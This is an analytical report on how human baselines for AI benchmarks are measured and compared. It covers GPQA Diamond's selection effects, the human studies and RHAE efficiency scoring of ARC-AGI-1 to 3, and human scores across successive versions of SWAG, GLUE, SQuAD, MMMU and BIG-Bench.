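GPQA's designers used human results for nearly the opposite purpose. They wanted questions that specialists could answer but skilled people from other fields couldn't, even with a search engine. Two experts in the relevant field and several skilled outsiders tried each question. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the outsiders scored only 34%, despite having unrestricted web access and spending over 30 minutes per question on average. Guessing would score 25%, because each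 question has four options.

The most widely used part of GPQA is Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, both experts had to get a question right and most of the outsiders had to get it wrong. In practice, the designers accepted some questions that one expert missed, if that expert had made a clear mistake.

Like the two-solver rule in ARC-AGI, the expert requirement shows that the questions have answers people can find. It also helps catch errors in the answer key, since two experts guessing blindly would both agree with the key only about 6% of the time. It can't catch every error, because experts sometimes share a misconception with the question's writer. LabIndex, an online listing of benchmarks, cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the Diamond questions may be invalid.

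ARC-AGI has no equivalent of GPQA's outsider requirement. In GPQA, outsiders' failure is the main evidence that a question demands expertise, but only when experts succeed, because outsiders can also fail a question that is badly worded.

### Why human scores on Diamond are partly circular

Suppose two experts each have a 65% chance of getting any question right, and all the questions are equally hard. The designers keep only the questions that both experts answered correctly. The two experts have a perfect score on those questions, but new experts of the same ability would still average 65%. The selection has raised the recorded human score by 35 points without making the questions any easier.

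Diamond's selection rule lowers the outsiders' scores as well as raising the experts', so it exaggerates the gap between the two groups. If three people guess blindly and the designers keep only the questions that most of them missed, the three will score about 17% on that subset, while new guessers would score about the expected 25%.

The scores are only partly circular, because questions do differ in difficulty and the selection also picks out some that are truly easier for experts and harder for others. LabIndex gives the original experts' accuracy on Diamond as 81.3%. If two experts tried each question and at least one was right every time, both must have been right on about 63% of the questions. The selection rule therefore accounts for much of the 81.3% accuracy.

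New experts provide a better estimate. For *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI recruited people with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions, to compare them with its o1 model. They scored just under 70%, according to a *Nature* report quoted in HumanProgress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. That is about 11 points lower than the original experts scored, as one would expect with a selected set of questions. Selection may not explain the whole fall, since the new experts could also have been less motivated or less closely matched to the questions.

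Two other scores often given for Diamond, 65% for PhD experts and 34% for skilled outsiders, come from the larger pool of questions that the designers collected before filtering. They don't measure performance on Diamond itself, though Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page presents them that way.

In 2024, whether OpenAI's o1 beat humans on Diamond depended on which of these baselines was used. It scored about 78%, above the unfiltered pool's 65% and the new experts' 70% but below the original experts' 81.3%. By June 2026, LabIndex listed top models at 93% to 94%, above all three baselines.

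## Human results on ARC-AGI-1, 2 and 3 compared

Most versions of ARC-AGI have several human pass rates, so how far the rate has fallen across the series depends on which figures one compares. The table lists the main ones. Panel scores count tasks that at least two people solved, unless the table says otherwise.

| Tasks | People tested | Attempts allowed | Unit of success | Average human score | Panel score |
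|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, 100 private puzzles | 2 testers | Unknown | Puzzle | 97% and 98% | 100% (at least one solver) |
| ARC-AGI-1, easier public half (400) | 783 crowd workers | 3 | First test grid | 76.2% (72.6% with two attempts) | 98.8% (at least one solver) |
| ARC-AGI-1, harder public half (400) | 946 crowd workers | 3 | First test grid | 64.2% (60.2% with two attempts) | 98.8% (at least one solver) |
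| ARC-AGI-2, all candidates | 407 members of the public | Unclear | Test grid | 62% | Below 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2, tasks kept (probably) | Same study | Unclear | Test grid or task | 66% or 75% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2, 120 semi-private tasks | Same study | 2 | Unclear | 60%, or at most 53% by an outside estimate | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-3, 25 public games | Members of the public (458 or 486 in the whole study) | 1 play | Whole game | 42% (45% averaged by game) | 100% |
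| ARC-AGI-3, 110 private games | Same study | 1 play | Whole game | Unpublished | 100% |

### Two starting points for ARC-AGI-1

The two testers, who took the private set, scored more than 30 points higher than the crowd workers did on the harder public half. Chollet and colleagues note that the private set has generally turned out to be more difficult than the public half, so the gap must come from the people and the conditions, not the puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) still cites the two testers' scores to support the claim that the tasks are easy for people, without describing who the testers were.

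Even among crowd workers, the baseline pass rate on ARC-AGI-1 depends on which puzzles are used. LeGris and colleagues measured a two-attempt pass rate of 72.6% on the easier half of the puzzles and 60.2% on the harder half. An earlier study by some of the same researchers used only 40 puzzles from the easier half and reported 83.8%.

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2, it listed a panel score of 98% for ARC-AGI-1 in a row labelled "at least 2 humans", but neither of the figure's likely sources fits that label. According to a note under the table, the figure covers public tasks, which suggests that it comes from LeGris and colleagues. They found that 97.8% of the tasks in the harder half were solved by at least *one* worker within two attempts. The figure also matches the better tester's score on the private set.

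Two people tested the 100 puzzles in ARC-AGI-1's private set. One solved 97, the other solved 98, and together they solved all 100, so 95 were solved by both. The set therefore scores 95% by the standard that ARC Prize applies to ARC-AGI-2, which requires at least two people to have solved each puzzle. ARC-AGI-2 scores 100% because only puzzles that met this standard were included, so its higher score doesn't mean that it is easier.

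### The ARC-AGI-2 study

Chollet and colleagues held three rounds of testing between November 2024 and May 2025, mostly in San Diego. Up to 34 people at a time worked individually at computers in a conference room. They had 90 minutes and received $115 to $150 for coming, plus $5 for each task they solved. The 407 participants attended 515 sessions in total, so some came more than once. Their results had no clear relationship with any background trait they reported, such as occupation or programming experience.

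Human testers of ARC-AGI-2 made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids, and 8,277 (62%) succeeded. This is the best documented human average for ARC-AGI-2, but it covers every candidate task, including those the designers later rejected. It also scores each grid separately, so someone who solves one of a task's two grids has one success and one failure.

Chollet and colleagues also report that people solved 66% of attempted test grids, and 75% when results are grouped by task. They give both figures just after describing how they selected the tasks, so the figures presumably cover the tasks they kept, which include the easy puzzles in the training set.

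The 75% is probably biased upward for another reason too. It seems to be an average of the tasks' pass rates, in which a task with two testers counts as much as a task with ten. A single-grid task could enter the benchmark only if at least two people solved it, so its recorded pass rate must be 100% if two people tried it and at least 67% if three did. Tasks with few testers therefore raise the average, however hard they are.

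The semi-private set matters most for comparing people with models, because ARC Prize uses it for its leaderboard. The launch table lists a human average of 60% and labels the results as semi-private, with two attempts allowed. ARC Prize published that table in March 2025, before the testing had finished, and didn't show how it calculated the average.

The outside estimate of at most 53% comes from the LessWrong post that criticised the two-solver rule. The post uses a chart by Chollet and colleagues that shows about 4.8 solvers per semi-private task. They had said that about nine or ten people attempted each task on average, and 4.8 out of nine is 53%.

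The number of testers is the weak point in this estimate. Dividing the 13,405 attempts by the 1,417 candidate tasks gives 9.5, which may be where "nine or ten" comes from. But each attempt is at a single grid, so a person who tried both grids of a task is counted twice. Dividing by the 1,848 grids gives 7.3 people per grid. If the semi-private grids had that many testers each, 4.8 solvers would mean a pass rate of 66%. With eight testers it would be 60%, the same as in the launch table.

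Anything from about 50% to 66% fits the published totals, so 53% is not a safe upper limit. A reasonable working figure is 60%.

### The ARC-AGI-3 study

For the third version, ARC Prize replaced the large rounds of testing with small sessions several times a week at a centre in San Francisco. Participants again had 90 minutes. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, they received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they finished, and got through about nine games on average. They knew which actions were available but had no instructions, and nobody told them that the games came from an AI benchmark.

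Each person could play each game only once. They could restart the current level at any time but couldn't return to completed levels. They were asked to finish after 20 minutes, and the session ended after 30. ARC Prize discarded the results of a few people who rushed through the games and dropped difficult ones to look for easier ones, and attributed their behavior to a misunderstanding of the bonus. But participants earned $5 for every finished game and had a fixed 90 minutes, so leaving a hard game early was a sensible way to earn more. Other participants may have done the same less conspicuously.

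The playing times are consistent with that. The median successful play lasted 8.1 minutes and the median failed play 5.9, so most people who failed stopped well before the 20-minute prompt.

In the results ARC Prize has released for the 25 public games, players completed 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. One game, lp85, accounts for 54 of the plays because it was already in a July 2025 preview, and players completed only 15 of them. The pass rate rises to 45% if each game is weighted equally or if lp85 is left out.

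The ARC-AGI-3 games vary widely in difficulty. All ten people who played r11l finished it, compared with two of the 14 who played bp35. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the plays succeeded.

No table of human pass rates is public for the 110 private games. ARC Prize takes its official model scores from private games, so those scores have no matching public human average. Under the admission rule, the average recorded pass rate is at least 20% if ten people tried each private game and at least two finished it. If the designers are right that these games are harder, the average is also below the public games' 42% to 45%.

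*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) provides some independent evidence on the public games. It recruited people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and asked each to complete three of the 25 games while thinking aloud. The dataset has 144 successful plays by 64 people. The pass rate was 75% if everyone played exactly three games and the 64 include those who never succeeded. Neither assumption is certain, and the participants had first passed a practice level, so the figure is at most a hint that other testing conditions could produce a much higher score than 42%.

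In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders estimate from the released plays that the average tester scored 48% on these games. This is a score on RHAE (Relative Human Action Efficiency), which gives partial credit for unfinished games and depends on how many actions a player used. It isn't a pass rate, and it is close to 42% only by coincidence.

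### Counts that disagree

ARC Prize gives different participant counts for the ARC-AGI-3 study. Its post on human performance gives 458, *ARC-AGI-3* gives 486, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published in September 2026, gives approximately 500. The count of 458 may leave out people whose results ARC Prize discarded. A difference of this size hardly affects the averages.

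The number of people per game matters more. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that exactly ten members of the public tested each game. It also reports 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, an average of about seven per game. Apart from lp85, the public games had between 10 and 15 plays, so the other candidates must have averaged fewer than seven.

Both statements could be roughly true if the designers stopped testing a game early when it was going badly. If each of the 110 private games had ten plays, those and the 342 public plays would total 1,442. That would leave 1,451 plays for the 279 rejected candidates, or about five each.

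Discarded plays could also be part of the explanation. At nine games per session, 486 people would have produced nearly 4,400 plays, about 1,500 more than the paper reports. If many of the missing plays were too short to count as attempts, nearly all of those were failures, and people would have finished a smaller share of the games they started than the published results suggest.

### One puzzle or a whole game

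An ARC-AGI-3 player must complete every level to get credit for a game. According to *Schema* (2026), a paper about an AI system that learns unfamiliar environments, the 25 public games have 183 levels, an average of 7.3 per game.

*ARC-AGI-3* reports that players completed 1,614 levels of these games. Each of the 197 unfinished plays ended at one more level, which the player reached but didn't complete. (The paper counts 340 plays here instead of 342, which makes no real difference.) Players therefore completed 89% of the roughly 1,811 levels they reached.

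A player who has an 89% chance at every level finishes a six-level game with probability 0.89⁶, which is 50%. That is the result for tr87, a six-level game that six of 12 players finished. Over 7.3 levels the chance is 43%, very close to the 42% that ARC Prize observed. The same calculation also fits reasonably well when the games are grouped by length:

| Levels in the game | Number of games | Plays completed | Expected at 89% per level |
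|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | 57 of 104 (55%) | 50% |
| 7 or 8 | 11 | 65 of 173 (38%) | 39% to 44% |
| 9 or 10 | 5 | 23 of 65 (35%) | 31% to 35% |

Length can explain how half of a game's players fail it even though it has no level that most people would fail. Much of the difference in pass rates must have other causes, however, since r11l and sp80 both have six levels but have pass rates of 100% and 17%.

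With partial credit, human results on ARC-AGI-3 are close to those on ARC-AGI-2. Players completed 63% of the 2,543 levels in their 342 plays, counting levels they never reached as failures, while the ARC-AGI-2 averages are 60% to 66%. If ARC-AGI-2 required people to solve six puzzles in a row, with a 62% chance on each, only about 6% would succeed.

The change of unit could therefore explain the whole fall between the second and third versions. Levels and puzzles may still differ in difficulty. The first level of each game is deliberately easy, players can restart a level many times, and what they learn on one level helps them on the next. An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle gives its solver two attempts and no practice. Nobody has determined what kind of level would be as hard as a puzzle.

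### Conflicting solving times

*ARC-AGI-3* puts the average solving time at about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task and 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task, but neither number agrees with the published studies. A tenfold increase would otherwise be strong evidence that the second version is harder for people, because the two versions share a format and comparing times might avoid the problem of units.

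LeGris and colleagues found that crowd workers took an average of 4 minutes 19 seconds per attempt on the easier half of ARC-AGI-1 and 6 minutes 39 seconds on the harder half. The second figure doesn't quite fit with the average session on that half, which lasted 29 minutes for five puzzles, or less than six minutes each. Even so, both averages are many times longer than 30 seconds.

Workers spent much of that time drawing the answer, and may have spent some of it describing the rule in words, which the study also required. LeGris and colleagues tried to isolate thinking time by adding up the pauses of at least five seconds in successful attempts. This gave 1 minute 6 seconds for the easier half and 1 minute 37 seconds for the harder half, two to three times the 30 seconds given in *ARC-AGI-3*. That figure may be right for a practised solver or for the simplest puzzles.

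Chollet and colleagues report an average completion time of 2.7 minutes (162 seconds) for ARC-AGI-2, little more than half the later figure of 300 seconds. Their average is also shorter than the one LeGris and colleagues report for ARC-AGI-1, but this difference is more likely due to the testing conditions than to the puzzles. The San Diego testers were timed and could earn a bonus, while the crowd workers had no time limit per puzzle and could be interrupted at home.

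### The size of the fall

The closest comparison between the first two versions is the harder public half of ARC-AGI-1 against the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, with two attempts allowed on both. People averaged 60.2% on the first and about 60% on the second, so there is no measured fall.

However, the second group, tested in San Diego, worked in a supervised room, earned roughly four times as much in base hourly pay, and received a bonus for every task they solved. If those conditions helped, equal averages mean that the ARC-AGI-2 tasks are harder. Chollet and colleagues also call them harder, saying that people could solve many ARC-AGI-1 tasks almost instantly while every ARC-AGI-2 task takes deliberate thought. Neither study gave both sets to the same people, so the size of the difference is unknown.

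The fall in human pass rates from ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3 is clearer. It is between 15 and 24 percentage points on the public games, depending on the averages used, or about 10 if the 53% estimate is right. It is probably larger on the private games. These figures measure the chance of completing one task as each benchmark defines it, and they are weak evidence of how much harder the underlying reasoning has become.

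The largest fall, from 98% on ARC-AGI-1 to 42% on ARC-AGI-3, is the least informative comparison because both the testers and the tasks differed. The 98% comes from the better of two unidentified testers solving single puzzles, and the 42% from hundreds of members of the public playing games of six to ten levels.

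## Scoring models against human efficiency in ARC-AGI-3

People finished 42% of their plays of the public games, but the models' official scores include no equivalent figure because ARC Prize doesn't score models on ARC-AGI-3 by pass rate. It uses RHAE, which gives less credit for a level if the model took more actions than people did, so a model could finish every game and still score 5%.

The idea of scoring models against human efficiency came out of the benchmark's preview. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) argues that games, unlike puzzles, can show how efficiently a player turns information into a working strategy. The total number of actions in a first playthrough includes both those used to learn how the game works and those used to carry out a plan.

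### From actions to a score

An action is a key press, a click or any other input that affects the game. Reasoning between moves does not count as an action, however long it takes. Restarting a level counts as one, according to *Tycho* (2026), a paper about an AI system that plays these games.

For each level a model completes, the scorer divides a human reference count h by the model's own count a, squares the result and limits it to 1.15:

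S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

If the reference is 10 actions and the model takes 20, the level score is (10/20)², or 25%. If the model takes 100, the score is 1%. An unfinished level scores zero.

The scorer then averages the levels of each game, using the level number as the weight. In a six-level game the first level counts for 1/21 of the score and the last for 6/21. If a model completes the first k of n levels, its game score is:

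G = min(1 + 2 + … + k, 1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + k·Sₖ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

The sum 1 + 2 + … + k caps the game score. A model that completes four of five levels can score at most 10/15, or 67%, however fast it was. *Witness* (2026), which introduces a puzzle benchmark that borrows the metric, points out that unusual efficiency on one level can therefore make up for a slow level but never for an unsolved one. The final RHAE is the plain average of the game scores.

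*ARC-AGI-3* explains each of these choices. Scoring by level keeps long levels from outweighing short ones. In the game vc33, for example, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 takes fewer than five. Later levels get more weight because players sometimes get through the early ones by luck. Without squaring, a model that needed twice as many actions as people would get half the credit, which the designers thought too generous.

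Official runs also stop a model once it has used five times the human reference on a level, so the run in the 100-action example would end after 50 actions. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level completed that slowly would earn less than 4%. That is true of the level itself, but players must complete the levels in order, so a model stopped on the third of six levels also loses its chance at the last three, which carry 15/21 of the weight. The cut-off could greatly lower the score of a model that is slow to understand a game and then plays it well.

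### Where the cap belongs

The April 2026 version of *ARC-AGI-3* prints the formula as min(1.15, h/a)², which caps h/a before squaring it and so allows a level score of up to 132%. But the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%.

The printed formula is almost certainly a mistake, because the official documentation supports the text. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* squares the ratio and then caps the score for each level at 1.15. *OPINE-World* (2026) and *Workspace Optimization* (2026), two papers about systems that play the games, also apply the cap after squaring and describe this as the official scorer's method.

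The difference between the formulas matters when a model does well on every level but one. Suppose a model reaches the cap on the first five levels of a six-level game. It can then take up to 1.26 times the reference on the last level and still get 100% for the game under the correct formula, compared with 2.27 times under the printed one.

### From the second-best player to the median

ARC Prize added the squaring and the level weights to the metric in its software on 9 March 2026, the month the benchmark launched. At launch, the reference for each level was the second-lowest action count among the people tested. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, ARC Prize left out the top player to avoid using an outlier as the standard.

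On 14 April, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) announced that the reference would now be the median player and that the cap on a level score would rise from 100% to 115%. ARC Prize gave two reasons. First, in at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and a wrong guess ruled out the shortest route. When the reference is close to the best anyone managed, a single unlucky guess can dominate a player's score. Second, a player could easily beat the reference on every level but one and still score below 100%, because the old cap gave no extra credit on the other levels to offset the bad one.

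ARC Prize puts the net effect at about half a percentage point, for both people and AI. That is a large change for models that were then scoring below 1%, but a surprisingly small one for people. If the second-best player finished a level in 10 actions and the median player in 12, the median player's score on that level would rise from 69% to 100%. ARC Prize doesn't explain in its post how it arrived at the half-point figure.

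ARC Prize also replaced 15 of the 25 public games with new versions on the same day. *Workspace Optimization* compares the published references for those 15 games and finds that their total rose 11.3%, from 9,215 actions to 10,253. The new definition can't be the only cause of the changes, because the total for one game, su15, fell by 36%. Moving from second place to the median can't lower a reference if the game and the players stay the same. Model scores on the public games from before and after 14 April are therefore not comparable.

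### Who the median leaves out

The median covers only the people who completed the level. ARC Prize ranks them from fewest actions to most and takes the middle person's count, or the higher of the middle two counts if an even number of people finished. With four or five finishers, the median is the third-lowest count.

The April change made no difference on levels that only two or three people finished, because models are still compared with the second-place finisher there. These tend to be the late levels, which carry the most weight. By ARC Prize's published counts, only two or three people finished the last level in five of the 25 public games.

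One of those games is sp80, where the slower of the two finishers sets the reference for the sixth and last level. The median player of the 12 completed only two levels. If the reference were the median over everyone who started, there would be no action count for the last level of the 15 games that most players failed to finish.

This is a defensible way to set a standard for efficiency, since nobody can know how many actions a person would have needed for a level they never completed. But "median human" is a misleading name for the reference, because on a hard level it describes someone who did much better than most.

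### What people would score

The same formula can be applied to people. The table shows what some invented players would score on a six-level game:

| Levels completed | Actions per level, compared with the reference | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All six | Equal | 100% |
| All six | 1.5 times | 44% |
| All six | 2 times | 25% |
| First five | Equal | 71% |
| First four | Equal | 48% |
| First four | 1.5 times | 21% |

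A player who clears four of the six levels can score at most 10/21, or 48%. A player who finishes all six but takes 50% more actions than the reference scores 44%, even though most people would say that player had beaten the game.

A typical player who finishes will still usually score below 100%, because the reference for each level can come from a different person. For example, a player who takes 20% fewer actions than the reference on alternate levels and 25% more on the rest scores between 86% and 93%, depending on which levels went well.

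For five of the public games, ARC Prize lists how far each game's ten players got. If they had all matched the reference on every level they completed, their average score would have been 67%. The average for each game would have ranged from 44% on ka59 to 100% on r11l, the only one of the five that everyone finished. Less efficient play would lower the real average. OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester across all 25 games seems about right.

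*Tycho* also ranks AI systems against 340 of the recorded human plays, first by levels completed and then, to break ties, by actions used. Counting ties as half, a system with an RHAE of 43.9% beat about 53% of the human plays, and one with 38.1% beat about 40%. So on the public games, a score of around 40% to 45% is roughly level with a typical person. The match is approximate because two systems with similar scores can have completed different numbers of levels.

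ARC Prize's 100% human level is therefore a reference point, and an average person would score less than half of that. The headline comparison at launch was even more confusing because it mixed two measures. The abstract of *ARC-AGI-3* contrasts humans, who can solve 100% of the games, with frontier AI systems, which score below 1%. The human figure is a panel score, while the AI figure is an RHAE. If the two-solver rule applied to models, a model would get full credit for a game when at least two of ten runs finished it, however many actions they took.

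A score of 100 has a different meaning on other game benchmarks. *VISTA* (2026), a paper about another game-playing system, also tests that system on AI GameStore, which divides a model's score on each game by the human median, so 100 means the model matched the median person's result on the whole game.

### The dispute over the metric

As soon as the benchmark came out, critics objected that its metric favours people by design. It compared models with the second-best person on each level, penalised any shortfall quadratically and gave no extra credit for beating people. A model that played as well as the average tester would therefore appear far below human level. The Decoder also warned that people and machines weren't measured on the same scale.

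Some critics added that nobody told the models to save actions. The official prompt says only that the model is playing a game and that its goal is to win. This complaint is weaker, since ARC Prize says that people got the same instructions. A few critics also argued that people have an advantage because they see a picture, while a model has to read the grid as data. ARC Prize's best evidence against this comes from tests with a harness, which is software that feeds a model the task and keeps its notes. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of the game tr87 without a harness and 97.1% with one, although the input format was the same. On bp35, it scored 0% both with and without the harness. The tr87 result shows that a model can do well with this format, but not that the format has no effect on scores.

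A separate objection is that RHAE mixes success with efficiency. A model that completes only the first level of a six-level game, at the reference speed, scores about 5%, and so does a model that finishes the whole game with four and a half times as many actions as people need. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the score alone. Similarly, in ARC Prize's published results for the preview contest, which used an early version of the scoring, an entry that completed 13 levels scored 6.7% and one that completed five scored 8.0%.

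Chollet has replied that the formula follows a standard metric from robotics and is meant to discount brute force and reward progress on harder levels. He said the testers were ordinary people, many of them unemployed or underemployed, while other benchmarks often use people with PhDs. He also said that the second-best count was well short of perfect play and that most of his critics could beat it.

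The robotics metric, Success weighted by Path Length, scores a robot on whether it reached its destination and how direct its route was. It is a precedent for combining success and efficiency in one number, but it compares the robot's route with the shortest possible one and doesn't square the ratio. A robot that travels twice the shortest distance gets 50%, whereas a model that takes twice the reference number of actions gets 25%. ARC Prize itself added the squaring and the human reference, the two features critics mainly object to.

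The winner of the preview contest completed 18 levels but took 255,964 actions, and ARC Prize concluded that some of the games were too easy to beat by random search. But official runs limit models to five times the reference number of actions, which already rules out search on that scale. In those runs, squaring mostly lowers the scores of models that take two or three times as many actions as people, and many human players also take that many.

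The testers seem to have been ordinary people, despite the suspicion that ARC Prize had recruited experts. But the critics were right that the second-best of ten ordinary people is still an unusually good player. The April change fixed much of this problem, at least on levels that most people complete.

RHAE is capped at 100%, so it can't distinguish a model that matches the human reference on every level from one that uses far fewer actions. *Tycho* reports two runs on the public games that both scored 100%, although one used 45% of the human references' total actions and the other used 39%. The second run also equalled or beat the best recorded human play on all 25 games. Researchers have started to publish figures that the score leaves out. *OPINE-World* lists the levels and games completed next to each score, and *VISTA* adds total actions.

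## Human scores across versions of other benchmarks

When designers replace a benchmark with a harder version, usually to lower model scores, human scores don't have to fall too. In three pairs of language benchmarks from 2018 and 2019, model scores dropped by 11 to 39 points between versions while human scores rose or stayed about level. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) records that models had already passed the human scores on two of the three newer versions, but the pairs are still useful because people took both versions.

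### Three pairs from 2018 and 2019

In SWAG, the test-taker picks which of four endings best completes the caption of a video. If a woman has just sat down at a piano on a stage, the right ending is that she sets her fingers on the keys. In *SWAG*, Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) tested people on 100 questions. One crowd worker scored 82.8% and a majority vote of five scored 88%, while the best model scored 59.2%. BERT, a language model that Google released later that year, scored about 86%.

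*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), the successor to SWAG, again measured human accuracy by a vote of five crowd workers, which scored 95.6%. The largest version of BERT scored 47.3%. The model that led on SWAG when that benchmark was released fell to 33.3%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

SWAG's human score of 88% comes from only 100 questions and has a 95% interval of about 80% to 93%, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the rise from SWAG to HellaSwag. A better explanation is that HellaSwag kept the passages on which crowd workers agreed most, and people score well on questions they agree about.

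GLUE is a set of nine English-language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reported a human baseline of 87.1, and only months later, by July 2019, the top model scored 88.4. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a replacement benchmark and estimated the human score on it at 89.8, while the best model in the paper scored 71.5.

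The average human score of 87.1 on GLUE partly reflects how clear the instructions and labels were, so the higher human score on SuperGLUE doesn't mean that SuperGLUE is easier for people. For each GLUE task, Nangia and Bowman gave crowd workers short instructions and 20 practice examples, then took a vote of five workers on up to 500 questions. This training didn't always teach the workers how the benchmark's labels worked. On a task about whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing, BERT scored nine points higher than the workers after training on 364,000 examples. On questions where all five workers agreed, the average human score across GLUE rose to 93.7.

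Wang and colleagues selected SuperGLUE's tasks partly for high human scores and low model scores, testing candidates on people and on a BERT model and dropping any that were too hard for people without extensive training or too easy for the model. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) also criticises the human baseline for mixing procedures. Scores for four tasks come from earlier papers, and the rest come from the votes of five workers on 100 questions per task. One task, RTE, is in both GLUE and SuperGLUE and could have been used to compare their human baselines, but Wang and colleagues reused the old human score of 93.6% instead of testing people again.

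SQuAD asks test takers to highlight the answer to a question in a paragraph from Wikipedia. Version 2.0 adds questions that the paragraph doesn't answer, which test takers should leave unanswered. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) reports that the human F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, fell from 91.2 to 89.5, while the share of exact matches rose from 82.3% to 86.9%. The best model's F1 score fell from 85.8 to 66.3.

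The procedure for measuring human scores also changed, from one person's answers in version 1.1 to a vote of about five people in 2.0. On SWAG, a vote of five workers scored five points higher than a single worker. About half of the questions in 2.0 also have no answer to highlight, so people can't miss an exact match on them by including an extra word. If both scores had come from one person's answers, the human F1 score might have fallen by more than 1.7 points, though probably by much less than the model's 19.5.

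### How adversarial filtering works

SWAG and HellaSwag owe much of their difficulty for models to adversarial filtering, in which designers use the failures of one set of models to build a test for others. For SWAG, it worked like this:

1. A language model wrote 1,023 wrong endings for each caption.
2. The designers assigned a few of these to each caption. They trained a group of simple classifiers on 80% of the captions to tell real endings from generated ones, and tested them on the other 20%.
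3. Where the classifiers easily spotted a wrong ending, the program swapped it for one that fooled them better.
4. The program repeated this with new random splits until the classifiers' accuracy had fallen from about 60% to nearly chance.
5. Crowd workers compared the real ending with five of the surviving wrong ones. The designers kept the real ending as the answer only if a worker ranked it first or second, and removed any wrong ending that the worker ranked first or called gibberish.

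This can make a test harder for models but not for people, because the classifiers rely on style, such as length and word choice, while people consider whether the event makes sense. A generated ending can match the style of a real caption and still describe something absurd.

The filter works only as well as the models behind it. BERT scored 74.8% on SWAG when it saw only the endings, so it must have found patterns that the simpler classifiers had missed. HellaSwag used a stronger model to write the endings and BERT to filter them. It also added how-to articles with longer endings, averaging 41 tokens (words or parts of words) compared with 13 for the video captions. A longer ending gives the model more chances to write something a person will recognise as nonsense.

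### Faulty questions that survive the filter

A filter that keeps only the questions models get wrong also tends to keep faulty questions, such as those with a wrong answer key or two good answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions are faulty, and a model matches the key on 90% of the sound questions and 10% of the faulty ones. Dropping every question the model gets right leaves 95 sound questions and 45 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 5% to 32%. If people match the key on 95% of sound questions and 5% of faulty ones, their score falls from 90.5% to 66%, even though the sound questions are no harder for them than before.

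When HellaSwag was being built, people scored only 60% on the video captions after filtering. The designers repeatedly replaced wrong endings that crowd workers found realistic, until the human score reached 94%. BERT's score on the captions also rose, from 25.5% to about 52% in the finished test, which suggests that bad questions had caused some of its earlier failures. People gained more than BERT, so the gap between them widened.

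Human checks miss some faulty questions. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025), an audit of HellaSwag, describes questions that are ungrammatical or nonsensical, and others with no good answer or more than one. People who write questions to fool models also make mistakes. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 supposedly unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 and found that 7% had an answer. Such faults can affect scores. In *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), GPT-4's score on a set of office tasks rose from 49% to 57% after corrections to faulty tasks and grading.

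Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran the most thorough test of adversarial filtering in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They studied a variant that drops whole questions, using each of 18 models in turn as the filter. On one task with three possible answers, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. But the filter kept a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators had disagreed, and the ranking of the models depended on which one was used as the filter.

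Disagreement over the answer to a question makes a wrong answer weaker evidence about the test taker. The question isn't necessarily faulty, since some sentences have two reasonable readings. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) raises the separate objection that filtering can remove whole skills from a test because the filtering model already has them. The remaining questions may be hard but not cover the ability the designers set out to measure.

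### Human scores that nobody measured

MMMU is a set of college-level questions with pictures. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) made it harder by removing questions that text-only models could answer, raising the number of options from four to ten, and presenting each question a second time as a screenshot or photo. GPT-4o's score fell from 69.1% on the original to 64.7% on the filtered questions, 54.0% with ten options and 49.7% with screenshots.

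The human score hardly changed between versions, but the second score is an estimate. *MMMU* (2023) gives three scores for human experts, and the middle one is 82.6%. Yue and colleagues estimated 80.8% for the new version, MMMU-Pro, from the experts' original answers, because testing experts again would have been slow and expensive. They kept the old result if an expert had written out a solution, and otherwise replaced the expert's answer with a random choice among the new options. They also assumed that showing the questions as screenshots would not affect human scores.

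This method could hardly have produced a large fall, because it assumes that extra options lower the scores only of people who guess. A plausible new option can also mislead someone who reasons carefully but not perfectly. Kang and colleagues' participants scored much lower when questions had more options, though partly because they made fewer lucky guesses. The true human score on MMMU-Pro could be close to 80.8% or well below it.

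BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of 23 reasoning tasks on which leading models came to score over 90%. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, replaced every task with a harder one, revising each until two reference models both scored below 70%. Their main results include a score for random guessing but none for people. The best model averaged 54.2%. (Their headline figure for it, 44.8%, is a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to a model's worst tasks.)

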